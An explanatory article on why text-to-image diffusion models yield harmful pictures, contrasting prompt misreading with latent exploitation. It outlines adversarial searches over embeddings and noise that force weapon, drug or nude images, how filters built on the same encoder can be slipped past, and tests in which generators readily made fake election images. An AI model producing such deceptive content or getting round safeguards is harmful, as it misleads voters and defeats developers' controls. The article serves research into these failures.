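# Why text-to-image models produce harmful images under adversarial prompts: misread prompts and exploited latent structure

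## How a prompt becomes a picture, and the two explanations for harmful ones

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey of the research, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) put the users of Stable Diffusion at more than 10 million and those of Midjourney at 14.5 million. Both are diffusion models, which make an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many steps.

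Text-to-image models can produce sexual, violent or hateful pictures, and convincing pictures of events that never happened. Sometimes a user asks for such a picture outright, but a prompt that looks harmless or like nonsense can also produce one. An adversarial prompt is one that somebody wrote or searched for to make a model produce what it should not. Researchers use these prompts to learn where models fail.

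The right fix for a harmful image depends on why the model produced it. If the model misread the prompt, better language understanding should help. If the input reached a harmful concept stored in the model, regardless of what the words mean, better language understanding would change little, and the developer would have to deal with the stored concept. Telling these cases apart requires knowing roughly how the model turns a prompt into a picture.

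### One prompt, step by step

Most research on attacks and defences uses Stable Diffusion, whose code and weights are public. It is a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a compressed version of the picture and expands the result at the end. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computing power, because removing noise from a full-size picture is slow. Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, written by Jonathan Whitaker and adapted by Ken Arnold, runs each stage in code.

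The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of 49,408 entries ("puppy" is number 6829). The model always takes 77 tokens, so the program pads shorter prompts and truncates longer ones.

The tokens then go to the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into the vectors that steer image generation. Stable Diffusion uses an encoder called CLIP; some other models use T5. CLIP looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the prompt. Its layers then mix information between tokens to produce the text embedding, which is 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so when the notebook's code swaps "puppy" for another token, the vectors before that position stay the same and all the vectors from there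 on change. A word's vector therefore carries some information about the words before it, which could let the encoder distinguish a river bank from a savings bank.

Generation also needs a starting point, the noise latent, which is a random array of 4 × 64 × 64 (16,384) numbers determined by a seed number. With the same prompt and settings, reusing the seed gives the same otter and changing it gives a different one. The finished picture, at 512 × 512 pixels in three colours, holds 786,432 numbers, 48 times as many as the noise latent.

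The next stage is the generative backbone, the network that removes the noise. During training, developers compress pictures, add a known amount of noise, and adjust the network until it can predict that noise from the noisy version, the noise level and the caption's text embedding. During generation, the network receives pure noise and makes the same kind of prediction. A small program called a scheduler subtracts part of the predicted noise, and the network predicts again from the slightly cleaner array. The otter picture takes 30 of these steps. One large step would not work because the network's prediction of the finished picture is blurry when the array is almost all noise, and only repeated small corrections sharpen it.

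The text enters at each of those steps through cross-attention. The backbone computes a query for each region of the half-finished picture, and a key and a value for each of the 77 token vectors. It compares the region's query with all the keys, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. A region where a head is forming might draw mostly on the vector for "otter", while the vector for "watercolor" contributes to texture across the whole picture. After the last step, a decoder expands the 4 × 64 × 64 array into pixels.

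Once the encoder has finished, the backbone works from vectors and never returns to the words. This allows the system to make a picture from a vector that corresponds to no word in its vocabulary. In a harmless example, the notebook's code averages the token vectors for "puppy" and "skunk" and feeds the resulting list of 768 numbers to the encoder in place of "puppy". The picture shows an animal that is half puppy and half skunk.

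### Classifier-free guidance

Left at this, the model follows prompts rather loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, a method that strengthens the prompt's effect by comparing predictions made with and without it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a single network for both jobs by discarding the label or caption of randomly chosen training examples. At each step of generation the network then makes two predictions of the noise, and the program combines them:

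guided prediction = prediction without prompt + scale × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

Suppose that, for one of the 16,384 numbers, the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At a scale of 7.5, the notebook's setting for the otter, the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.95. Guidance has increased the prompt's effect on this number from 0.10 to 0.75. If the prompt had made no difference to the number, the guided prediction would be 0.20 at any scale.

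The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes what different scales do. At a scale of 0 the prompt has no effect (0.20 in the example), at 1 the model makes its ordinary prediction with the prompt (0.30), and above 1 it also moves away from its prediction without the prompt. Ho and Salimans write the formula differently, as (1 + w) times the prediction with the prompt minus w times the prediction without it. Their w is the scale minus one, so the example becomes 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.20, which again gives 0.95.

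Guidance improves image quality but reduces variety, and the improvement can be large. Rombach and colleagues evaluated their text-to-image model using FID, which measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, with lower scores being better. A guidance scale of only 1.5 lowered the FID from 23.31 to 12.63.

The formula amplifies whatever difference the text embedding makes, and it has no term for what the words mean. An embedding that steers the picture towards violence therefore gets the same boost whether it came from a plain sentence or a string of gibberish.

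### Where the safeguards sit

Developers can intervene before the model runs, inside it, or after it has finished. Zhang and colleagues use the term "external safeguards" for measures that deal with the prompt beforehand. Some of these classify the prompt. Latent Guard, for example, measures how close a prompt is to a set of forbidden concepts and blocks it if it is too close. Others rewrite a harmful prompt into a safe one.

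Internal safeguards change what the generator itself does. One type, concept erasure, changes a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. Developers may retrain the text encoder, the whole backbone or only its cross-attention layers. A common method reverses the guidance formula. Suppose the 0.30 in the example came from a prompt for a forbidden concept. Training then pushes the network's output for that prompt below the unprompted 0.20, to 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 at a strength of one. Other internal safeguards leave the weights unchanged and steer away from a list of harmful concepts while the picture is forming. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 editing methods and found only three whose developers had considered adversarial prompts as well as prompts that openly name the forbidden concept.

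An image filter runs last, on the finished picture. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, lists Stable Diffusion's safety checker as a module separate from the tokenizer, encoder, backbone and decoder. The checker can withhold a picture but does not influence what the backbone draws.

Some current systems have a different layout. A multimodal language model processes the request and generates the image within one system, instead of using a small separate encoder to process the request. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as much better at understanding complex prompts than diffusion models, and found that they produced more unsafe images. Commercial products have also added reasoning. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the product's thinking mode can search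 the web and work out a basic prompt in detail before it makes the final image. A harmful picture from such a product may result as much from the intermediate reasoning as from the user's own words.

### Prompt misinterpretation and latent exploitation

Prompt misinterpretation occurs when the model acts on a meaning that an ordinary reader would not take from the prompt. For example, a user asks for a street without cars, and the model responds to "cars" but loses "without", filling the street with traffic. Leng and colleagues note that ambiguous or negatively phrased prompts can similarly be enough to trigger harmful output, even when the user has no malicious intent. The fault may lie in the encoder, if its vectors don't capture the intended meaning, or in the backbone, if the vectors capture that meaning but the network doesn't use it.

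Latent exploitation is a failure in which someone chooses an input because it reaches a harmful concept inside the model, regardless of what its words mean. The half-skunk is a harmless example of a related effect. A person who wants a certain result can search for numbers that produce it, or for odd strings that produce those numbers, whether or not the input makes sense to a reader.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If misinterpretation is the cause, the harm should persist when a paraphrase keeps the ambiguity and disappear when a rewrite rules out the wrong reading. The same error should also appear in harmless prompts with the same construction, and models with better language comprehension should fail less often.

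If latent exploitation explains the harmful images, the harm should depend on the vectors the model receives rather than on the wording of the prompt. Two inputs with no words in common should give similar pictures if their embeddings are similar, and an input that skips words, such as an altered embedding or a chosen noise latent, could work as well as text. Removing the harmful concept from the weights should help a great deal, provided it is really gone, whereas better comprehension of ordinary sentences should help little. An input fitted to one encoder may fail on a model with a different encoder, since the same string will produce different vectors. Changing one part of the pipeline while holding the rest fixed gives firmer evidence than any of these signs.

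The two definitions can overlap. If a nonsense string produces a violent picture, the case technically fits the first definition, because any meaning the model acted on is one that an ordinary reader would not have taken from the string. But if somebody found the string by searching for anything that produces violence, its meaning played no part in the choice, and latent exploitation explains more. The hard cases are strings that look like nonsense in English but contain fragments that we would expect the encoder to associate with something.

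Neither name is standard, and research papers mostly use other terms. Zhang and colleagues divide the field into robustness, which means that pictures keep to the sense of varied prompts, and safety, which means that the model does not produce malicious images. They pair robustness with untargeted attacks, which try to make the picture depart from the prompt in any direction, and safety with targeted attacks, which aim at a particular kind of forbidden content. They also separate malicious prompts, which contain the forbidden concept openly, from adversarial prompts, which leave it out. This is a narrower use of "adversarial prompt" than usual. These categories sort attacks by what the attacker wants and what the prompt looks like, not by cause. An attack counts as targeted whether it succeeds because the model misread a sentence or because a search found a useful vector.

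### Three meanings of "latent"

The word "latent" causes trouble of its own, because writers on image models use it for at least three different things.

In "latent diffusion", the word "latent" refers to the compressed pictures. The noise latent is a point in the space of these compressed pictures, and after 30 steps it has become another point in that space, which the decoder turns into an otter. Changes in this space can alter a picture without any change to the text. In one of the notebook's exercises, the prompt asks for a campfire in oils while the code nudges the array towards blue every few steps, and at a high enough setting the fire comes out mostly bluish.

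Some writers also call the text embedding latent. Rombach and colleagues describe their text encoder as producing a "latent code", though "latent space" in the same paper refers to compressed images. The text embedding has 59,136 numbers and comes from the prompt, while the image latent has 16,384 and comes from the seed. Zhang and colleagues call the first space the CLIP embedding space and the second the latent space, and they place a third between them for the features inside the backbone.

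Latent knowledge is what the model has stored in its weights and may never show in ordinary use. It has no position in either space. The prompt changes the embedding and the seed changes the noise latent, but the weights, of which the text-to-image model of Rombach and colleagues has 1.45 billion, stay the same from one picture to the next. "Latent exploitation" uses "latent" in this sense. The harmful concept is stored in the weights, and the text embedding and the noise latent are two routes by which an input can reach it. A developer who blocks one route, say by retraining the encoder so that a word no longer leads to the concept, does not thereby remove the concept from the weights.

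### When the model does what the user asked

Harmful images often result from compliance, in which the model understands a harmful request and carries it out. Both explanations instead assume that something went wrong between request and picture. A recent set of tests on election fakes shows compliance about as clearly as tests from outside a product can.

In spring 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan US law and policy institute, asked image generators for deceptive pictures about voting. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, repeated the tests on six generators in October, shortly before the midterm elections, and found real safety improvements at only one company. All six had produced fakes in the spring, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).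 By October, two made convincing fakes easier to create, and the rest had changed little.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes fake pictures of a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. In October Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, though EconoTimes adds that an invisible one remained. By contrast, OpenAI improved, and ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons.

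Misinterpretation is a poor explanation for these results, since the pictures showed what the requests described. Nothing in Ahmed's account suggests that the testers searched for unusual inputs either; they simply asked for the scenes. Some evidence also suggests that the systems could detect what was wrong with the scenes. In a separate part of the study, six chatbots received false election claims as text, and all six declined to endorse them even under pressure. This is only suggestive, because a chatbot's language model and its image generator may be separate components, and the generator may not detect what the language model does. Runway's behaviour is stronger evidence. For a scene of ballot tampering, it drew everything the testers had asked for except the ballots, which it replaced with ordinary mail. It is hard to see how a system could remove exactly the incriminating detail unless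 some part of it had identified that detail. We can't tell from the picture whether that part was the generator or a step that rewrote the prompt first.

The testers received this reply from Grok: "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." A chatbot's description of its own rules is weak evidence of what they are. But if the reply was accurate, the developer's policy permitted what the generator did, and the failure was in that policy.

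If harmful pictures come from compliance, one of the expectations above is also reversed. A clearer request should make the harmful picture more likely, and a model that understands language better should be better at producing it. So when a more capable model produces more unsafe pictures than a weaker one, that counts against misinterpretation as the cause of the extra pictures and suggests compliance instead.

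### A filter's mistake and the generator's

A product usually contains several components that process the prompt, and they can interpret it differently. A crude filter that blocks any prompt containing the word "shoot" will misread a request for a photo shoot in a park, even though the generator would have drawn a photographer. A filter can also pass a prompt as harmless when the generator correctly interprets it and draws the harmful image its writer had in mind. In this second case, only the filter has misread the prompt, so calling the whole event prompt misinterpretation would lead the developer to repair the wrong component.

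Reported success rates can hide this difference. Zhang and colleagues define a targeted attack as one that gets past the safeguards and also makes the model generate malicious content, so each success involves both the filter and the generator. A high rate might mean that the filter is weak, that the generator readily produces the content, or both. Leng and colleagues switched off all external safeguards in their main comparison, so it measured the models alone. Their results therefore do not measure what a customer of a filtered product would see.

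The filter and the generator are not always independent. A list of banned words shares nothing with the generator, so their mistakes are unlikely to coincide. But Latent Guard is a small trained layer on top of the same CLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion uses. If that encoder gives a harmful prompt a harmless-looking vector, the filter may miss the prompt, but the generator may also draw a harmless image. The dangerous prompts for such a filter are those whose vectors fall outside the region it blocks but still contain enough information for the generator to draw the forbidden image.

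## An automated search for failures in wording, noise and embeddings

A picture can go wrong because of the prompt's wording, the text embedding or the noise latent. Typing prompts into a model mostly tests the wording. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, built SAGE, a program that searches all three for inputs that make a model fail. They tested three diffusion models (Stable Diffusion, DeepFloyd and GLIDE) and StyleGAN-XL, a generator that doesn't use diffusion.

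Most of the failures SAGE found are harmless, such as a cat missing from the image. They still help explain harmful images because SAGE changes one kind of input at a time, which narrows down the stage where an image went wrong.

### How a classifier guides the search

Each search begins with a plain request such as "A photo of a cat" and looks for a change that will make the cat disappear. The model generates a picture, an image classifier estimates the probability that it contains a cat, and SAGE calculates which small change to the input would lower that probability. SAGE then makes the change and repeats the process, for up to 500 rounds when searching the noise.

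SAGE can change noise latents and embeddings in small steps because both consist of numbers. Words can't be changed this way, so for readable prompts SAGE also uses a language model to suggest plausible next words. SAGE then picks the suggestion whose vector is closest to the one the search reached.

A picture can fool the classifier into giving a low estimate even when the cat is in plain view, and Liu and colleagues found that this happened most of the time. They therefore combined several classifiers and an object detector, since one picture is less likely to fool them all. Drastic changes of style and fine-grained noise still fooled the combination, so they trained one more classifier on line drawings of the edges in photographs, which forced it to rely on shape instead of texture. In a test of 40 runs, adding the edge classifier raised the share of genuine failures, as judged by people,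 from 32.5% to 77.5%.

Seven students also checked the main results and judged whether the prompts read naturally. Three of them scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt, and an average below 3 counted as a failure.

The main experiments covered 20 everyday categories, including cats, cars and laptops. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the annotators confirmed a failure in 80.7% of the searches through noise, 87.5% of those through embeddings and 59.8% of those through readable prompts. These figures come from a determined search for failures, so they are a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. SAGE generated 100 pictures from each readable prompt and counted the search as a success if more than 10 of them failed. That is a fairly low bar, but on average 67.5% of the pictures from successful prompts failed.

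### Readable prompts that the model misreads

"A photo of a cat and fish" usually gives a good picture. When Liu and colleagues replaced "and" with "fighting", 97% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 contained no cat, because the model interpreted "fighting fish" as a kind of fish and drew that. This is a clear case of prompt misinterpretation, since a reader would expect "a cat fighting fish" to include a cat. Stable Diffusion 1.5, GLIDE and DeepFloyd did not make the same mistake.

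Other verbs also caused failures. When the prompt described a cat "tracking" bears, the cat was missing from 96% of the pictures. A cat "chasing" dogs gave a failure rate of 66%, which fell to 29% when "chasing" was changed to "playing with". The drop is consistent with misinterpretation, but a cat playing with dogs may also be easier to draw than a cat chasing them. Liu and colleagues note that some actions are rare in photographs and that others require the animal to be in a difficult pose.

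The project's web page, *Intriguing Properties of Text-guided Diffusion Models*, sorts the misread prompts, each at most 15 words long, into ten types. Some involve grammar, such as "a cat drawing a flower", which the model turned into a drawing of a cat and a flower. The model also merged separate objects, producing a wine bottle with a cat's head. Other types involve numbers, viewpoints, fractions or parts of things, as when "cat feet" produced fluffy human feet.

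### Comprehension and depiction

The failure with human feet could have two explanations. Either the encoder did not represent the prompt correctly, or it did and the generative backbone could not draw what the prompt described. To find out which kind of failure was more common, Liu and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DeepFloyd, which uses a large language model, T5-XXL, as its text encoder. Stable Diffusion's encoder, CLIP, was trained to match pictures with captions. Liu and colleagues think this makes it good at identifying objects but poor at capturing the relationships between them.

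The table gives the share of pictures that people judged to be failures, for five of the ten types.

| What the prompt tests | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|
| Specific actions | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| Which noun a verb belongs to | 90.4% | 26.5% |
| Which noun an adjective belongs to | 91.5% | 31.4% |
| Keeping subject and object apart | 78.9% | 42.6% |
| Words with striking visual associations | 73.3% | 38.6% |

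If a model with a stronger encoder avoids most failures of one type, those failures probably came from misreading the prompt. The large drops in failures for verbs and adjectives fit this explanation. The drop for actions is small, and the pictures suggest that the two models failed for different reasons. Stable Diffusion tended to produce an attractive picture with the key object missing, as if the encoder had not conveyed the request. In 33.2% of DeepFloyd's pictures, all the objects were present but looked strange or distorted, which suggests that the encoder had conveyed the scene but the backbone could not draw it. Fractions gave a similar result. When asked for half of something, Stable Diffusion sometimes showed no sign of the idea, while DeepFloyd often drew a half-covered face or a cat's face floating on its own.

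The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because DeepFloyd differs from Stable Diffusion in its backbone and training as well as its encoder, and any of these could account for part of the difference. The choice of prompts may also favour DeepFloyd. The published examples are prompts on which Stable Diffusion failed, and if the comparison used the same ones, none had been selected to make DeepFloyd fail. When SAGE searched DeepFloyd directly, it found misread prompts in 52.1% of runs, not far below the 59.8% for Stable Diffusion. The stronger encoder therefore seems to have fixed many specific misreadings but left many others.

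### Ordinary noise that gives bad pictures

When SAGE searches through noise, it keeps the prompt fixed and makes small changes to the noise latent. Some of the resulting images are distorted beyond recognition. Others look natural but show only the object's usual background, without the object.

A search like this can find trivial failures. If it changes the numbers too much, it produces an array that no random seed would ever give, and it is unsurprising when a model fails on input unlike anything in its training. The values in genuine noise latents follow a bell curve, so Liu and colleagues used the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check of whether a set of numbers fits one. They counted a noise latent as an outlier if the test gave a p-value below 0.05, or if its mean or variance was too far from the normal values.

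By this measure, 12.7% of the noise latents that SAGE found on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were outliers, compared with 75.0% for the baseline, a standard attack method. The annotators confirmed only 12.5% of the baseline's failures, so about 3% of its searches produced a real failure from ordinary noise. A threshold of 0.05 also rejects about 5% of genuine noise, so SAGE's outlier rate is only about 8 percentage points higher than expected for genuine noise.

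The test checks the values in a noise latent but not their order, so a latent sorted from its smallest number to its largest would pass, although chance would never produce it. Random sampling gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues picked five categories that SAGE had identified as fragile (umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp) and generated 5,000 pictures of each from random noise. The share of pictures unrelated to the prompt was 2.7% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% for version 1.5 and 50.5% for GLIDE. Typical categories would presumably fail less often, but the results show that these failures occur even with random noise.

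The distorted pictures also occurred in random sampling. Noise latents close to a bad one gave similar distortions, and so did the same noise with different prompts. Since the distortions persist when the text changes, the text encoder is unlikely to be the main cause, and the problem must lie mostly in how the backbone handles certain noise latents.

Neither explanation of harmful images really covers these cases, because the model has not misread "A photo of a cat" and nobody has reached a harmful concept. The cases show that the noise can determine what appears in a picture, whatever the prompt. A chosen noise latent may therefore recover a concept that a developer has removed, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) points out that concept erasure methods generally ignore the structure of the noise.

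### One added vector that overrides the prompt

The last kind of search keeps the prompt's wording and the noise fixed and adds a single token vector to the end of the prompt. This vector, like the average of "puppy" and "skunk", need not correspond to any word. With the right vector, "A photo of a cat" always produced a car. Adding the word "car" instead often produced a picture with both a cat and a car. Some vectors were universal, meaning that each overrode prompts about different objects and with different sentence structures.

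Liu and colleagues also found vectors that made the model produce images of weapons, drug use, nudity and blood. This closely fits latent exploitation, because the search selected each vector only for the image it produced, and the prompt itself was harmless.

SAGE's only evidence about harmful content is this set of example pictures. The success rates come from the 20 everyday categories, so we can't tell whether a weapon is easier or harder to produce this way than a car. The method also requires access to the model's internals, because a prompt box accepts only text. Whether strings of real characters can change a picture in a similar way is a separate question.

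It is less clear which part of the model causes the failure. In the car example, the altered prompt had a CLIP similarity of 0.742 to the original prompt and 0.546 to "A photo of a car". Liu and colleagues conclude that their vectors attack the diffusion process, since CLIP still places the altered prompt closer to the original cat prompt. But they also attribute the failure to CLIP, which they think gives too much weight to the last word of a prompt. These two explanations are hard to reconcile. A single similarity score is also a crude measure, because changing only a few token vectors could have a large effect.

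### Iced coke in a tea cup

SAGE's classifiers detect whether an object is missing but don't explain why something else has replaced it. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied cases where the replacement is something the prompt never mentions. When asked for "a tea cup of iced coke", Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and SDXL (a larger version of Stable Diffusion) all drew the drink in a glass. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training pictures, in which iced coke usually comes in a glass. They call the problem Latent Concept Misalignment because the glass is a hidden, or "latent", third concept.

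To see how common the problem was, the researchers started with 50 hand-collected pairs of concepts and had the language model GPT-3.5 suggest more of the same kind, which gave 499 pairs. They generated 20 pictures for each pair and had people check all 9,980. For 272 pairs, none of the pictures was correct. Of these pairs, 173 involved a hidden third concept, including drinks in the wrong container, local dishes in foreign places, mismatched outfits and animals in the wrong habitat.

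Their remedy gives SDXL only the concept that tends to get lost, such as "tea cup", during the early steps of generation, and the full prompt after that. SDXL then produced at least one correct picture in 20 for more than half of the 173 pairs, whereas plain SDXL had produced none. The remedy does not change the encoder or the weights, so SDXL must already have been able to draw iced coke in a tea cup. Extra attempts may explain part of the improvement, because the method can repeat the later steps up to three times, but a model that had failed 20 times out of 20 was unlikely to succeed just by trying again.

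Better training and better prompts also helped. DALL-E 3, which OpenAI trained on more detailed captions, failed completely on fewer than half of the pairs. When Zhao and colleagues retested the tea cup example in July 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 and the latest versions of Midjourney and DALL-E 3 still did badly with the plain prompt. Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompt improved DALL-E 3's pictures, though not reliably.

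When a person wants a tea cup and gets a glass, the model has misinterpreted the prompt. The glass comes from an association stored in the model's weights, but this isn't latent exploitation because nobody chose the words to reach something harmful.

### How one object displaces another

The early steps of generation also matter in Du, Li and colleagues' *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023). Their program kept the noun for the wanted object and changed or added other words until the object disappeared or blended with something else. It succeeded for 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones, across the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Those rates may be too high, because a single CLIP classifier judged success, and SAGE's trouble with classifiers suggests that some of the missing objects may have been there.

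The study's more lasting contribution is its account of what causes the failures. One cause is that some objects take shape sooner than others. Changing "peak" to "peafowl" in a prompt about a mountain made the mountain vanish. Du and colleagues measured how quickly each half-finished picture came to resemble the final one, and found that the peafowl formed at a markedly different speed from the mountain. They propose that the faster-forming object takes over the outline of the picture and leaves no room for the slower one.

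To check where this happens, they also encoded "A photo of a mountain" and "A photo of a peafowl" separately and then joined the two embeddings, so that the encoder could not mix them up. Almost nothing of the mountain appeared in the picture. This is a single case, but it points to the backbone more directly than the DeepFloyd comparison does, because the model was the same throughout.

Objects with similar outlines can also merge. The prompt "A silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather shaped like a salmon. To test the idea, Du and colleagues let the model begin drawing a salmon, then switched the prompt to "a photo of a feather" after a few steps. The model turned the salmon's outline into a feather. When they switched to "a magician", no magician appeared.

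The remaining cause is words with two meanings. The prompt "a photo of a bat" produced an image of the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" produced a baseball bat. Du and colleagues used a heat map to confirm that the model had linked the word "bat" to the stick. They count this as a failure because the animal was the target. But most people would also think of baseball on reading "a bat and a ball", so the case is not a misinterpretation as defined earlier. An automated search that checks only whether the original object has disappeared cannot distinguish a mistaken reading from a sensible one.

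The evidence from this work and from Zhao and colleagues concerns salmon, feathers and tea cups. It shows how unintended content can enter a picture, but neither study measured harmful content or how often unintended content is dangerous.

### What newer models still get wrong

These studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and much has improved since. The best score on GenEval, a popular test of simple requests involving objects, colours and counting, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. However, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GenEval 2* that the automated judges in fixed tests such as GenEval fail to keep up with newer image models, so old scores can become misleading.

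Some of the old failures persist in a more specific form. *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Malakouti and Kovashka, 2025) tested five models on ten common actions with the usual roles reversed, such as a mouse chasing a cat. The models tended to draw the cat chasing the mouse. DALL-E 3's pictures averaged 68.9 on an automated score of how well they matched the prompt, and 84.9 on how well they matched the prompt with the roles swapped.

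But the models could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is also rare, so neither the mouse's role as pursuer nor the rarity of the scene is enough to explain the failure. Malakouti and Kovashka conclude that the familiar version of the scene is so common in the training data that the models draw it instead. They tested this by training SDXL further on pictures of related scenes, such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat. The gap between the reversed score and the correct one shrank from 23.1 points to 7.9, nearly all because the reversed score fell from 79.7 to 65.8. The correct score rose only from 56.6 to 57.9, which suggests that the extra training mainly made the model less likely to draw the familiar scene. Even so, people preferred the retrained model's pictures to SDXL's in 69% of comparisons.

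*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) gives the newest models a much harder test. Its 801 prompts set strict requirements that a viewer can check, such as a compass on a boat whose needle points towards the setting sun. To avoid the kind of error that affected SAGE, the grading program marks the relevant objects and lines on the picture before measuring them. Its verdicts agreed with people's on 95.3% of questions. Google's Nano Banana Pro did best among dedicated image models, meeting every requirement in 23.9% of tasks, compared with 14.9% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5. The prompts are difficult by design, so these scores do not measure everyday performance.

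Hu and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, which raised the score from 14.9 to 33.0. This separates comprehension from depiction more cleanly than the comparison with DeepFloyd, because only the text changed and not the image model. The score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 on tasks that required a calculation, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131, but fell from 18.4 to 12.5 on spatial and three-dimensional tasks. The language model can work out what each die should show, but its rewrite apparently can't make the image model better at perspective. Rewriting the prompts with another model, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference overall, so the quality of the rewrite matters a lot.

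Leading models still miscount objects. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) found that Nano Banana Pro (listed as Gemini 3 Pro Image) and FLUX.2 lost points mainly by drawing the right kind of object in the wrong number, while Ideogram 3.0 more often left out a requested element. *FineGRAIN* (2025) catalogues 27 faults across six models, including colours on the wrong objects, distorted limbs and scenes that are possible but unlikely. These newer tests measure how faithfully a model follows a prompt, so they too do not show how often the same errors lead to harmful pictures.

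The noise latent may partly explain the miscounting. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that it influenced the number of objects more strongly than the prompt did. With the noise fixed, the model placed objects in nearly the same positions for different prompts and sometimes drew the same number. *Determinism of Randomness* (Yan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) also reports that changing only the seed can greatly affect how faithfully a picture follows its prompt, and *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats the choice of seed as central to whether a requested object appears. A tester who generates one picture per prompt may therefore blame the wording for a failure that a different seed would have avoided.

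## Harmful pictures that the prompt did not ask for

The associations that a model learns from its training pictures can add nudity or violence to a picture, just as one of them put iced coke in a glass. The best-known evidence comes from prompts that researchers collected from Stable Diffusion users in 2022. In another case, in 2026, ChatGPT and Grok produced gruesome pictures when asked to restore a photograph that nobody had supplied.

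### Prompts chosen for the pictures they produced

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced a test set called I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They took the prompts from Lexica, a website that stores pictures people have made with Stable Diffusion, along with each picture's prompt and seed. They searched the site for 26 words and phrases related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, and kept the prompts behind the top 250 pictures for each search. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained.

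Lexica's search engine compares the query with the pictures rather than their prompts, so a search for "theft" returned pictures whose CLIP vectors were close to the vector for "theft". I2P therefore includes both prompts that openly describe something gruesome and prompts that mention nothing gruesome.

An automated scorer of abusive language rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, and the scores were only weakly related to how often a prompt produced inappropriate pictures. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that blocking bad words would do little good, which seems right. Some users who wrote the other 98.5% may still have wanted harmful pictures, since a calm description of a corpse contains no abusive language, but nobody recorded what the users wanted.

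The researchers generated ten pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, without any safeguards, and ran two classifiers on the results. NudeNet detects exposed genitals, and Q16 was trained on pictures that people in the United States had rated on a scale from immoral to moral. At least one of the classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures. This unsafe rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. A user who tried 25 of the prompts could expect at least one to produce almost nothing but flagged pictures.

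Q16 tends to flag harmless pictures too, and Schramowski and colleagues put its false positive rate at roughly 9%. If the classifiers missed nothing, the true share of inappropriate pictures would be about 33%. Neither figure applies to everyday use of Stable Diffusion, because the researchers found the prompts by searching for inappropriate pictures.

### Nationality and nudity

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives clearer evidence of an association that the wording cannot explain. Schramowski and colleagues used prompts consisting of a nationality followed by the word "body". They generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries with the same settings, so any large difference between countries had to come from the nationality.

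On average, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity. For Japan the figure was over 75%, and the terms "Japanese" and "Asian" produced significantly more nudity than any other ethnic or geographic term. Countries in Europe, Asia and Oceania generally had higher rates than those in Africa or the Americas. When the prompt specified Americans from the United States, some pictures were charts comparing average bodies, which a web search for such a phrase might also return. The researchers designed the test to examine how the model portrays Asian women in particular, but the published rates do not separate women from men.

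Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-2B-en, a collection of 2.32 billion web pictures with English captions. LAION had labelled possibly inappropriate pictures in the wider collection, but Stable Diffusion's developers chose not to exclude them. Schramowski and colleagues used CLIP to retrieve the 100 pictures closest to each of their 50 prompts. About 90% of the pictures for Japan were explicit, compared with an average of 22%, and Indonesia, Thailand and India were also in the top five. The researchers trace this to a long-standing Western tendency to sexualise Asian women, which English-language websites reproduce and the model learned.

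The explanation is broadly convincing, but the data and the model's output match only loosely. On average, Stable Diffusion produced more nudity than the retrieved pictures contained, but for Japan it produced less. The retrieval also relied on CLIP, and if CLIP associates "Japanese" with nudity, it would rank nude pictures first even if the collection had plenty of clothed ones. Since CLIP is also Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the association could be in the encoder, in the generative backbone or in both.

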